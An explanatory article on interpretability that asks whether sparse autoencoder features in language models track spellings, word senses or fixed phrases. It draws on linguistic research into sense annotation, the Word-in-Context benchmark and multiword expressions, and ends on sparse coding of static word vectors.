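# Do sparse autoencoder features track word senses, surface strings or phrases?

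## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its features get their names

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into simpler parts called features. One SAE has thousands or even millions of features, and most have a short label in plain English, such as "outer space", "legal terms" or "deception". SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its inner workings. Researchers use the labels to describe what a model represents and how it reaches an output, and some safety researchers hope to catch reasoning or deceit that the output does not reveal.

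A feature labeled "banks" might respond to the letters b-a-n-k, to the idea of a financial institution, or to one phrase in which the word often occurs. Labels are usually written in a way that doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, each of them a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model looks up each token in a table and gets back a vector, that is, a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in every sentence, whether the word before it is "river" or "central". The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention module, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their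 output to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a sum, which in simplified form, after k layers, is

hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ)

Here h₀ is the vector from the table, and a and m are the contributions of each layer's attention module and MLP. The vector hₖ is the token's activation at layer k.

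The token's own vector h₀ stays in the sum at every depth unless a later layer cancels it, so information about the spelling can survive deep into the model. Attention adds information about the context. An activation for "bank" can therefore hold both, and an SAE can find either in it. In the usual text-generating models, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation for "bank" can reflect "river" in "river bank" but not in "the bank of the river".

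### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

The most direct way to study an activation is one number at a time. Inside an MLP, each number is the output of one neuron. Some neurons conveniently stand for one thing, but many others respond to several unrelated things. These are called polysemantic neurons.

Polysemantic, which describes units inside a network, is easy to confuse with polysemous, the linguist's term for a word with several related meanings, as "mouth" has for a face and for a river. One can occur without the other. A neuron that responds to song titles and also to dates is polysemantic, though neither is ambiguous. A feature that responds to the token "mouth" wherever it occurs does one consistent thing, even though the word has two meanings across the texts where the feature is active. That feature will seem simple to someone who describes it by spelling but mixed to someone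 who describes it by meaning.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full account of superposition, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions to represent more properties than it has dimensions. The properties then interfere with one another, because activity along one direction looks like slight activity along its neighbours. This interference does little harm if each property is rare, since two of them seldom occur together.

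Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five properties of an input in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each axis of the plane corresponds to a neuron, and five directions cannot all lie along two axes, so each neuron responds to several properties.

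This shows that superposition can happen in networks the researchers built for the purpose, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can also arise in a network with enough neurons for every property.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, it should be possible to recover the stock. That is what an SAE attempts. It takes an activation x, with n numbers, and its first half, the encoder, computes a value for each of m features, where m is much larger than n:

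f = σ(Wx + b)

W is a matrix with one row per feature, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. The i-th value, fᵢ, is the activity of feature i on that token. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from these values:

x̂ = Df + c = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The columns of D, here d₁ to dₘ, form the dictionary. Each is the direction that one feature contributes, and c is another offset. Training adjusts W, b, D and c over a very large number of tokens to make the following quantity small:

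L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild activations well without separating anything, but too heavy a penalty makes it rebuild them badly. Training usually also holds each dᵢ at length one, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the values in f and lengthening the directions to compensate.

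Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used this design on small models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and it is still the baseline. The dictionaries have since grown. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, aiming for an average of 80 or 160 active features per token.

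The main variants differ in σ and in how they enforce sparsity:

- **ReLU**, the original choice, turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest to the penalty, which has the side effect of pulling the remaining values below their proper size.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the others to zero; *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes one for OpenAI's GPT-4o with k = 64.
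- **BatchTopK**, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced, applies the same budget to a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one.
- **JumpReLU** gives each feature a threshold, which it learns in training, and passes on only the values above it.

None of these variants has a term for meaning in its training objective. Training favors any direction that helps to rebuild activations using few active features, and that direction may correspond to a spelling, a sense or a phrase. Barez and colleagues use "bank" to illustrate how the features can vary with dictionary size. A small SAE may have one feature that is active on "bank" in both financial and geographical texts. A larger SAE may split that feature into one for investment banks and another for river banks, or it may have low-level detectors of the token "bank" in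 any context.

The penalty can also be lower when a single feature represents a combination of directions. Suppose the activation for "bank" in "central bank" consists of 3 units along a direction for the word and 4 units along a perpendicular direction for monetary policy. If the dictionary has those two directions, the penalty is λ(3 + 4) = 7λ. If it instead has a single direction for the combination, the penalty is 5λ, because the combined vector has length 5, and the reconstruction is just as good. The penalty therefore pushes an SAE with spare features to dedicate one to any combination that occurs often, even if the model itself never treats the phrase as a unit.

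A probe, an older tool, works in the opposite order, starting with a property the researcher has chosen. It is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect that property from activations. To build one for the financial sense of "bank", a researcher would label several hundred sentences as financial or not, collect the activation at "bank" in each, and fit weights that separate the two groups. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information, but Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses it. They also recommend training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels as a control, since success there comes from the probe's own flexibility.

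Unlike a probe, an SAE isn't given a property to look for, so somebody has to work out afterwards what its features respond to. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish features from concepts. They define a feature as a number that the SAE computes, and a concept as a characteristic of a text that one can describe in words. A feature is interpretable only if its values match the presence or absence of a single concept.

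### How features get their labels

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers have a second language model write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model under study and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed the second model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strength given, and asked for a short description. They estimated the cost at about 200 dollars per million features. Many earlier pipelines used only the snippets with the highest activity. Paulo and colleagues found that this often produces a specific label that fits those snippets but misses the rest of what the feature responds to. Using snippets from the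 whole range of activity captures more of what the feature responds to, but the label can become too broad to be informative.

The next step is to score the label on other texts. In the oldest method, simulation, a language model is given only the label and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Cunningham and colleagues gave examples from an early layer of a small model. A label about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, one about legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no label. Two scores that need less computation have since become common. In detection, the scoring model decides whether a whole snippet activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in a snippet are the ones that activate the feature.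 Comparing the two is useful here because, according to Paulo and colleagues, a label that gets the tokens right but the contexts wrong can do well on fuzzing and less well on detection.

These labels describe the texts that activate a feature, but not the feature's effect on what the model writes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) emphasises this gap. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that lists the output words most closely aligned with the feature's direction. Nearly all labels in circulation, including those that mention deception, still come from activating texts.

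### Three readings of one feature

Take a feature whose ten most activating texts all come from financial news. In each the activity falls on the token "bank", and in each the bank is a central bank that has just changed its interest rate. A labelling model might well write "banks and monetary policy". At least three accounts of the feature fit these texts. It may track the string "bank" and nothing else, which would make it a surface feature: one whose activity depends on the tokens or the spelling, whatever they mean. It may track the financial sense, in whatever words. Or it may track the phrase "central bank". The accounts differ in what they predict for other texts:

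| What the feature tracks | "river bank" | "lender" | "central bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string "bank" | active | silent | active |
| The financial sense | silent | active | active |
| The phrase "central bank" | silent | silent | active |

All three rows are the same in the last column, and all ten texts belong in that column, so more texts of the same kind would not help tell the three accounts apart. "River bank" and "lender" separate these three accounts, but not every possible one. A feature that needed both the string and the sense would give the same results as the phrase feature on these texts. Telling those two apart takes a further text, such as "the bank raised its overdraft fees".

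A feature that responds to "bank" regardless of its meaning can still produce ten financial texts in a row, and the likelihood depends on the corpus. If 19 in 20 occurrences of "bank" are financial and the ten texts are in effect a random draw from those occurrences, all ten will be financial with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In a corpus of business news, the result is close to certain.

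*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is an older demonstration of how much the corpus matters. It studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, by collecting the ten sentences that activated each one most. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia opened with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the 25 neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each. Annotators also agreed on a pattern in 82 percent of the top-ten lists for randomly chosen directions, against 14 percent for random sets of sentences, so a direction with no special role can produce a coherent list. SAE features are active on far fewer texts than these neurons and directions, and may well be cleaner.

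The scoring step may not catch the mistake. A usual test mixes texts that activate the feature with random texts that do not, and very few random texts contain the word "bank". If the activating texts are again mostly about central banks, the labels "the word 'bank'", "financial institutions" and "central banks" will all separate the two groups almost perfectly. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) points out that a standard score also does not show whether a label fits many other features equally well. Of 722 features that human experts had labelled, 101 had the label "plural nouns". McCann proposes testing each label on pairs of texts, one that activates the feature and one that activates a similar feature instead.

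Newer protocols have moved in this direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label on texts from different articles than those used to write it. It also adds harder negative examples, in which the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. For the "bank" feature, these might include texts about river banks, if a neighbouring feature responds to them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) go further and have an AI agent propose competing explanations and write prompts to decide between them. This produced better labels than a single pass did.

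It is hard to say exactly how often ordinary labels go wrong. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to judge the labels of 16,384 features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each researcher gave a final verdict by hand on only about a hundred features, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. This gave a rough estimate that the labels explained between 45 and 51 percent of the features well. Kim and colleagues also separated labels that miss a pattern of spelling or word form from labels that miss a pattern of context, but the researchers differed widely on the size of each group. One researcher said that "surface-level patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones", and wanted to type in a sentence and see whether the feature responded.

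## How linguists decide what counts as a word sense or a fixed phrase

To say that a feature tracks the financial sense of "bank", or the phrase "central bank", a researcher needs a way to decide when two uses of a word share a sense and when several words form a unit. Linguists and dictionary makers have worked on both problems for decades and have produced useful tests and large sets of annotated sentences. They have also found that people often disagree about these decisions, which limits what we can reasonably expect of a feature.

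### Unrelated and related meanings

A few words have several meanings by historical accident. A "match" can be a stick for lighting fires or a sports contest, and a "bat" can be an animal or a club for hitting a ball. Linguists call such words homonyms. The meanings of a polysemous word, by contrast, are related. Haber and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy*, a survey of the research, give the example of "school", which can mean a building, an administration, a sports team or an institution. Polysemy often follows a pattern. The name of an animal may also name its meat, as "chicken" does, and the name of a container may also name its contents, as "bottle" does.

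Homonyms make the clearest test cases, but they are rare. Haber and Poesio cite one estimate that about 4 percent of English words have unrelated meanings and another that 40 percent of frequent words are polysemous. Some researchers think almost every noun, verb and adjective is polysemous to some degree. Checking whether a feature separates the two meanings of "bat" is therefore an easy test, and it covers only a small part of the vocabulary.

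The border between homonymy and polysemy isn't sharp. Speakers differ over whether two meanings seem related, and a word's history doesn't settle the question, because someone must still decide how far back to look. Haber and Poesio conclude that the similarity between a word's senses can range from near identity to complete unrelatedness.

Most computational work on word senses takes its list of senses from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English that began at Princeton University. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, one set per meaning, and a word has one sense for every set it belongs to. This suits tests of features well because it shows both which meanings of a word differ and which words share a meaning. But WordNet doesn't mark whether a word's senses are related, and many of its distinctions are very fine. In *Making fine-grained and coarse-grained sense distinctions,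 both manually and automatically*, Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum point to three of its senses for the verb "play" (playing on an instrument, playing a melody, and playing an instrument), all of which can describe the same event.

Dictionaries divide the same words into senses differently. Palmer and colleagues compared WordNet's entry for "shake" with the one in Hector, a dictionary project of Oxford University Press and the computer company DEC. Unlike WordNet, Hector has separate senses for shaking hands, shaking a fist and shaking one's head, but it doesn't separate gentle tremors, rapid vibrations and swaying as WordNet does. Hector has 27 senses and WordNet 15, including phrases such as "shake off". Both divisions are defensible. A feature that was active on handshakes but not on shaken fists would match a whole sense in Hector but only part of one in WordNet.

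### How often annotators agree

Linguists usually check a list of senses by having two people label the same sentences independently and counting how often they choose the same sense. Palmer and colleagues did this with 29 verbs for Senseval-2, a 2001 competition for programs that identify word senses. The verbs averaged about 16 WordNet senses each, and two annotators with linguistic training agreed 71 percent of the time. For nouns and adjectives, which had fewer senses, agreement was 85 percent.

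Palmer and colleagues then merged related verb senses into groups and counted any two choices from the same group as agreement, which raised the agreement rate to 82 percent. Merging senses cannot lower the rate, because annotators who chose the same sense also chose the same group. A later experiment is better evidence that the groups are easier to tell apart. Annotators used the groups from the start, with explicit criteria for each, and agreed 86 percent of the time.

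Percentages like these also depend on how often each sense occurs. If a word has two senses and one accounts for 90 percent of its uses, two annotators who assigned the senses at random in that proportion would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. Agreement of 71 percent on a verb with 16 senses, several of them common, can therefore reflect more understanding than 82 percent on a word with one dominant sense.

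Much of the disagreement between annotators comes from the sense inventory and the sentences themselves rather than from carelessness. Palmer and colleagues examined 50 sentences with the verb "develop". In some, a person developed a better way of doing something, and annotators had to decide whether a way is more like a product or a theory, because WordNet has a separate sense for each. WordNet had no sense for developing land, so annotators stretched other senses to fit. When a tumour developed, they had to choose between a sense for things that arise spontaneously, like a religious movement, and one for natural growth, like a flower's. That choice requires medical knowledge that few doctors would claim to have. Writers may also intend two senses at once. A writer who says a musician "played superbly" probably means to praise both the handling of the instrument and the performance of the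 melody.

In *OntoNotes*, Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006) accepted a list of senses only if annotators agreed on how to apply it. Two people annotate a sample of 50 sentences for each word. If they agree on fewer than 90 percent, a linguist revises the groups of senses and the annotators try again. This reduces WordNet's 22 senses of "drive" to a handful, including operating or travelling in a vehicle, forcing something into a position ("drive a nail", "He drives me mad") and hitting an object so that it moves fast ("drive a golf ball"). Because the groups are revised until annotators reach 90 percent agreement, that figure is little evidence about English as a whole. The words that never reach it are more informative. Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013) give "leave" as an example in *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, and conclude that some words may not have senses distinct enough for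 consistent annotation.

### Kilgarriff's case against fixed senses

In *I don't believe in word senses*, first published in 1997, Kilgarriff (2008) took the more radical view that searching for the right list of senses is a mistake, because a word has no set of senses until somebody has a purpose for dividing up its uses.

Linguists use tests to tell an ambiguous word from one with a single broad meaning. One of the better tests relies on crossed readings, in which the word is understood one way for one subject and another way for the other. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean that both women brought a fish or that both brought a medieval weapon. It can't mean that one brought a fish and the other a weapon, so "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" is true even if Tom raised his left hand and Dick his right, so "hand" has one meaning that covers both.

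Kilgarriff found that this test works in clear cases, where it isn't needed, but fails when intuitions are unclear. For example, people aren't sure whether saying that Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry can mean that she bought plants and he bought food, and their answers change with the wording. The test also requires a sentence in which both uses fit the same grammar, and for many words no such sentence exists. A sentence can also sound odd for reasons unrelated to a list of senses. "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" is odd, but a dictionary that added a sense for every such case would never be complete.

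Kilgarriff judged the evidence from psychology too variable to serve as a general test for separate senses. A person who has just heard "bank" recognises both "river" and "money" faster than unrelated words. If the context fits only one of the two meanings, the advantage for the other disappears within about a fifth of a second, which looks like a choice between separate senses. But with "firm", people were still quicker to recognise "solid" when the context called for the meaning "strict", though they were not quicker to recognise "strict" when it called for "solid".

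His alternative starts from what dictionary makers do. They take examples of a word from a large collection of texts, sort them into clusters of similar uses, and try to work out what the uses in each cluster have in common. A cluster becomes a sense if it is frequent enough and readers could not have predicted it from the word's other uses. Both conditions depend on the dictionary's readers and on the texts.

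Kilgarriff tried this on "handbag", which seems to have only one sense. The British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words, contained 715 examples, and about 97 percent of them fitted the ordinary definition. Some of the rest referred to Margaret Thatcher's handbag as a political symbol, or to handbags as weapons. A football manager, or the journalist quoting him, described a scuffle between players as "handbags at 10 paces". Around 1990 "handbag" was also the name of a genre of dance music. General dictionaries omit that sense because it is so rare, but it would be prominent in a collection of music journalism from the period.

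This doesn't make meaning arbitrary. Kilgarriff accepted that almost anyone with a reason to read a sentence about a pike also has a reason to tell the fish from the weapon. His argument that senses depend on a collection of texts and a purpose matters mainly for the many words with related senses. It also applies to SAEs, because training sorts a word's uses in a way that depends on the training texts and the goal of rebuilding activations from few active features. We have no particular reason to expect the result to match WordNet, so a mismatch is weak evidence that a feature ignores meaning. Anyone who claims to have found a feature for "the" legal sense of a word should say whose list of senses they are using.

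### Similarity of meaning as a matter of degree

Erk and colleagues asked people to judge meaning in context without requiring that each use of a word belong to exactly one sense. They showed annotators pairs of sentences that shared a word and asked how similar its meaning was in the two, from 1 ("completely different") to 5 ("identical"). The annotators had no training and no list of senses. In the larger of two rounds, eight people rated every pairing of ten sentences for each of 26 words, a total of 1,170 pairs.

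In one pair of sentences, "account" referred to a user account in a software system and to a bank account. The eight ratings were 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, which average 3. Another pair described a landscape with a "neat" appearance and images that made messy reality "neater" than it is. Its ratings averaged 4, although the second use is a metaphor.

Between 39 and 52 percent of ratings, depending on the round, were 2, 3 or 4, so the annotators did not treat the question as yes-or-no. Their ratings were also fairly consistent. In the larger round, the average correlation between two annotators was 0.62, and each annotator's correlation with the average of the others ranged from 0.58 to 0.82.

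In a companion task, the same people rated how well each WordNet sense fitted a given use. They gave the top rating to more than one sense in 30 percent of cases. In SemCor, a corpus labelled in the traditional way, the figure is 0.3 percent. Annotators who had just done a traditional task, choosing one best sense per use, gave multiple top ratings in 23 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for those who started with the graded task. This suggests that senses look neatly separated in annotated corpora partly because of the instructions annotators were given.

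Erk and colleagues also tested whether the ratings behave like distances. They converted each average rating s into a distance, 6 − s, and checked every set of three uses of a word. If uses are like points in space, the longest of the three distances can't exceed the sum of the other two. The longest distance exceeded that sum in fewer than 1 percent of the sets in the first round and in none in the second. The test is lenient, because even two identical uses are given a distance of 1. Still, the ratings are compatible with treating uses of a word as points in a space, as a language model's activations do. A researcher can then test whether two uses that people rate as similar also activate similar features, without first choosing a dictionary.

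### The Word-in-Context benchmark

Graded ratings take a lot of work to collect, and tests of language models more often use a yes-or-no version of the question. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced the best-known one, the Word-in-Context benchmark. Each item has two sentences that contain the same noun or verb, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. The answer is no for "bed" in "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" and "I keep a glass of water next to my bed when I sleep". It is yes for "window" in "The expanded window will give us time to catch the thieves" and "a two-hour window of clear weather".

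The sentences come from the usage examples in WordNet, in the collaborative dictionary Wiktionary and in VerbNet, a database of English verbs. A pair counts as having the same meaning if the source lists both examples under one sense. WordNet splits meanings finely, with more than 40 senses for the verb "run", including "move fast" and "travel rapidly". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados therefore removed pairs whose senses were close neighbours in WordNet's network or shared one of its 44 broad categories. The final test set has 1,400 pairs, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings, and no word appears in more than three of them. A model that gave each word one fixed vector could do no better than guess, because the word's vector would be the same in both sentences.

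Four people labelled 100 test pairs each without a dictionary, and their answers matched the benchmark's 80 percent of the time. On a sample of the pairs that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had removed, agreement was 57 percent, where guessing would give about 50. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary readers can barely tell many of WordNet's senses apart. However, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados expected people to score considerably higher than 80 percent on the test pairs if they could see definitions of the senses.

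The best model in the original experiments, a large version of BERT, reached 65.5 percent. A crude method that averaged the fixed vectors of all the words in each sentence and compared the two averages reached 58.7 percent. Some of the questions can therefore be answered from the general topic of the sentences, without attention to the target word.

Prompted models did badly on the benchmark for years, and GPT-3 scored close to chance. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *WiC is Not WSD*. They suspected that models had seen the original items in training, so they built 1,185 new pairs from WordNet examples and 2,798 pairs for 20 words with clearly distinct senses, such as "apple", "crane" and "seal". They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The best model got 75 percent right on the WordNet pairs, which involve finer distinctions, or 80 percent when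 the prompt listed candidate senses. The best scores on the clearly distinct senses were 89 percent without a list and 96 percent with one. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores probably understate what the strongest current models can do.

On the clear distinctions, the models recognised at least 93 percent of the pairs with different meanings but, depending on the prompt, only 56 to 74 percent of the pairs with the same meaning. They tended to split meanings more finely than the benchmark does. Zhou and colleagues then had people re-examine 140 of the models' errors on the fine distinctions. In 76 of them, the annotators sided with the model. Only one person judged most of these cases, and the annotators could see the model's explanation, which may have swayed some verdicts. Still, the result fits the earlier human scores. Much of the apparent error on fine distinctions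 is disagreement about where one sense ends and the next begins.

Researchers have since adapted the benchmark to SAEs. Both sentences always contain the same word, so the benchmark can't test whether a sense feature also responds to other words with similar meanings, as it should. A feature could separate the two meanings of "bed" perfectly and still not respond to "mattress" or "riverbed".

### Classes of multiword expression

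Deciding when several words form a unit is no easier. Linguists use the term multiword expression for a combination with some property, often its meaning, that its parts do not predict. The most influential classification comes from a 2002 paper by Sag and colleagues. In simplified form, it has four classes:

| Class | Examples | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expressions | "by and large" | The words never change, and nothing can come between them |
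| Semi-fixed expressions | "kick the bucket", "car park" | The words can take endings ("kicked", "car parks"), but their order stays the same |
| Syntactically flexible expressions | "spill the beans", "look up", "make a mistake" | Other words can come between the parts ("look the number up"), and many can change order |
| Institutionalised phrases | "traffic light" | The meaning follows from the parts, but speakers prefer this combination to others that would make equal sense |

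An SAE's sparsity penalty favours frequent combinations, so a feature for an institutionalised phrase such as "traffic light" or "central bank" may reflect only how often the words occur together. Expressions like "kick the bucket" are better test cases for whether a model represents a meaning that belongs to the whole phrase.

Laporte (2026), in *Choosing features for classifying multiword expressions*, objects that the line between the semi-fixed and flexible classes rests on intuition about whether speakers can divide an idiom's meaning among its words. They can with "pull strings", where "pull" corresponds to using and "strings" to personal connections, but not with "kick the bucket". Many idioms fall in between, and a researcher who studied 5,000 Dutch expressions gave up sorting them this way. Laporte prefers to change one thing about a sentence and check whether the result is still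 acceptable and still means the same.

Substitution, the simplest of these tests, replaces a word with a synonym to see whether the phrase keeps its meaning. "Buy a car" keeps its meaning when "purchase" replaces "buy", but "kick the bucket" no longer means "die" when "pail" replaces "bucket".

Linguists insert words into a phrase to test how fixed it is. Laporte applies this test to combinations such as "make a joke", in which the noun carries most of the meaning. "He made his joke" is acceptable, but "He made Ann's joke" is not, because the joke has to belong to the person who makes it. This constraint comes from the combination, since "He made Ann's car" and "He reported Ann's joke" are both acceptable.

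In the paraphrase test, linguists check whether a single word can replace the whole phrase. "She took a look at it" means roughly "She looked at it", which suggests that "took" adds little. Laporte warns against using this test as a definition. "He has the aim of getting rich" can be rephrased as "He aims to get rich", but "He has the goal of getting rich" has no such paraphrase because English lacks a verb "to goal". The "aim" and "goal" sentences otherwise behave alike.

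These tests are useful for studying SAEs because they produce pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. If a feature is active on "kick the bucket", a researcher can check whether it is also active on "kick the pail".

### Ratings of compounds and of idioms in context

How closely a noun compound's meaning matches that of its parts is also a matter of degree. In 2011, Reddy, McCarthy and Manandhar asked people to rate how literally words are used in English compounds, from 0 to 5, with 5 the most literal. In *Losing My Composure*, Jenkins, Raimundo Schulz and colleagues (2026) discuss the puzzling score of 2.7 for "web" in "web site", which is fairly high for what began as a comparison with a spider's web. One explanation is that "web" on its own now usually means the World Wide Web, so people no longer notice the metaphor. Jenkins and colleagues add that the raters had seen a definition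 of "web site" that mentioned the World Wide Web, which may have raised the score.

A compound can also be literal in one part and not in the other. A "bosom friend" is a friend, but the literal meaning of "bosom" contributes little to the phrase. A single score for the whole compound would hide this difference, as would comparing a feature's response to the compound with its response to only one of the two words.

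The ratings can also shift over time. Jenkins and colleagues collected new ones for 26 English and 23 German compounds, using sentences from successive decades. They found only a small trend in the direction linguists have proposed, with compounds drifting away from the meanings of their parts. Their raters judged each compound in a particular sentence, so these ratings are easier to compare with a feature's activity than a single score for the compound in general.

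Many idioms can also be used literally, so researchers can compare the two meanings while keeping the words the same. *Topic Aware Probing* (Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, 2024) describes several datasets that allow this. One of them, VNIC, contains English verb-noun combinations in sentences labelled as idiomatic or literal. "We will blow our own trumpet" is idiomatic, while a sentence about an angel "blowing a yellow trumpet" is literal. Similarly, "make a face" is idiomatic when a girl makes a face at her mother, but literal when someone makes a face on a snowman with a carrot and two buttons. The 2022 SemEval competition added a paraphrase task, in which systems had to judge how close a sentence with an idiomatic phrase was to one with a correct paraphrase and to one with a wrongly literal paraphrase.

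Topic is a confound in this kind of data too. Sentences about real trumpets tend to mention music or angels, and Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher found that BERT and a related model tell idiomatic from literal uses mainly by topic. A feature could also separate them by topic without responding to the idiom.

### What to require of a sense feature or a phrase feature

A sense feature must distinguish different uses of one word and respond similarly to different words with the same meaning. To test a feature for the financial sense of "bank", a researcher can check that it is inactive on "river bank" and active on "lender", though the response to "lender" may be weaker because some lenders are not banks and few words are exact synonyms. If the feature is also active on "Share prices fell after lunch", it probably tracks finance in general. A feature that responds only to the word "bank", and only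 in its financial sense, depends on more than spelling but does not qualify as a sense feature.

Word order matters because, in most language models, a token's activation does not reflect later tokens. In the benchmark's sentence about trash on the bed of the river, "river" comes too late to affect the activation for "bed". A researcher can rewrite the sentence so that the clue comes first, or measure the features at a later token. Otherwise, a feature may appear to miss a distinction that the model lacked the context to make.

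A phrase feature must respond to the whole phrase and not to either part. A feature for "kick the bucket" should be inactive on "kick the ball" and "fill the bucket", but this test isn't quite enough. Suppose "kick" and "bucket" each add 2 to a feature's value, and the feature becomes active above 3. It will be inactive on either word alone and active on the phrase, but also active on "She gave the door a kick and dropped the bucket". Ruling this out requires sentences that contain both words but not the phrase.

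Literal uses and paraphrases show what a phrase feature tracks. If a feature for "kick the bucket" is also active when someone kicks a real bucket, it tracks the sequence of words. If it is active only when the phrase means dying, it may track the idiom, and if it is also active on "passed away", it may track the idea of dying. "Central bank" has no separate literal meaning, so a feature for it has to be tested on phrases that share one of its words, such as "central station" and "savings bank", and on other names for the same thing, such as "monetary authority".

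A feature's failure to separate two uses of a word counts more against it when people agree that the uses differ in meaning. Nearly everyone separates a river bank from a financial one, so a "bank" feature that is active on both has clearly failed as a sense feature. The eight people who compared user accounts with bank accounts gave ratings ranging from 1 to 4, so several of them would not object to a feature that treats the two alike. Wrong labels also lower the best possible score, so if one label in five is wrong, a feature that always draws the correct distinction will score 80 percent. It therefore makes sense to start with pairs on which nearly all annotators agree and to report the doubtful ones separately. A feature that separates two uses people consider identical has not necessarily found a hidden sense, because it may be responding to the topic or grammar of the sentences.

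## Sparse coding of word vectors before large language models

Researchers used sparse decomposition to look for word senses several years before anyone trained an SAE on a large language model. They had some success, and *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and other work on SAEs still cite the best-known result. But that result is about word vectors, which mix a word's meanings together in a way that a language model's activations mostly don't.

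### One vector for all the uses of a word

A static word vector, or word embedding, is a list of a few hundred numbers that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Programs such as word2vec learn each word's vector from the words that occur near it in a large corpus, so "blouse" and "trousers" get similar vectors. "Tie" gets a single vector, although it can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. *sense2vec* (2015) described such a vector as a superposition of the word's meanings, argued that this mixture harms programs that rely on it, and proposed a separate vector for each sense.

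Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that the mixture has a simple form. They took two random words, counted every occurrence of either as an occurrence of one invented word, and computed a vector for the invented word while keeping all other vectors fixed. The new vector lay almost exactly in the plane of the two original ones (the cosine of the angle averaged 0.97, where 1 would be exact). It was therefore close to a weighted sum:

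v(new) ≈ αv(w₁) + βv(w₂)

Here w₁ is the more frequent word. Its weight α stayed near 1, while w₂'s weight β was roughly 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r, where r is the ratio of w₁'s frequency to w₂'s. A word ten times rarer than its partner had a weight of about 0.5, although it supplied only one in eleven of the pair's occurrences.

The logarithm comes from the way these vectors are built. The inner product of two words' vectors approximates their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often the words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose w₂ supplies a tenth of the invented word's occurrences. A word that occurred only near w₂ now occurs equally often near the invented word, but the invented word is ten times as frequent as w₂, so the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence falls to a tenth. This lowers the PMI by 2.3, but the PMI can still be positive if the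 association with w₂ was strong.

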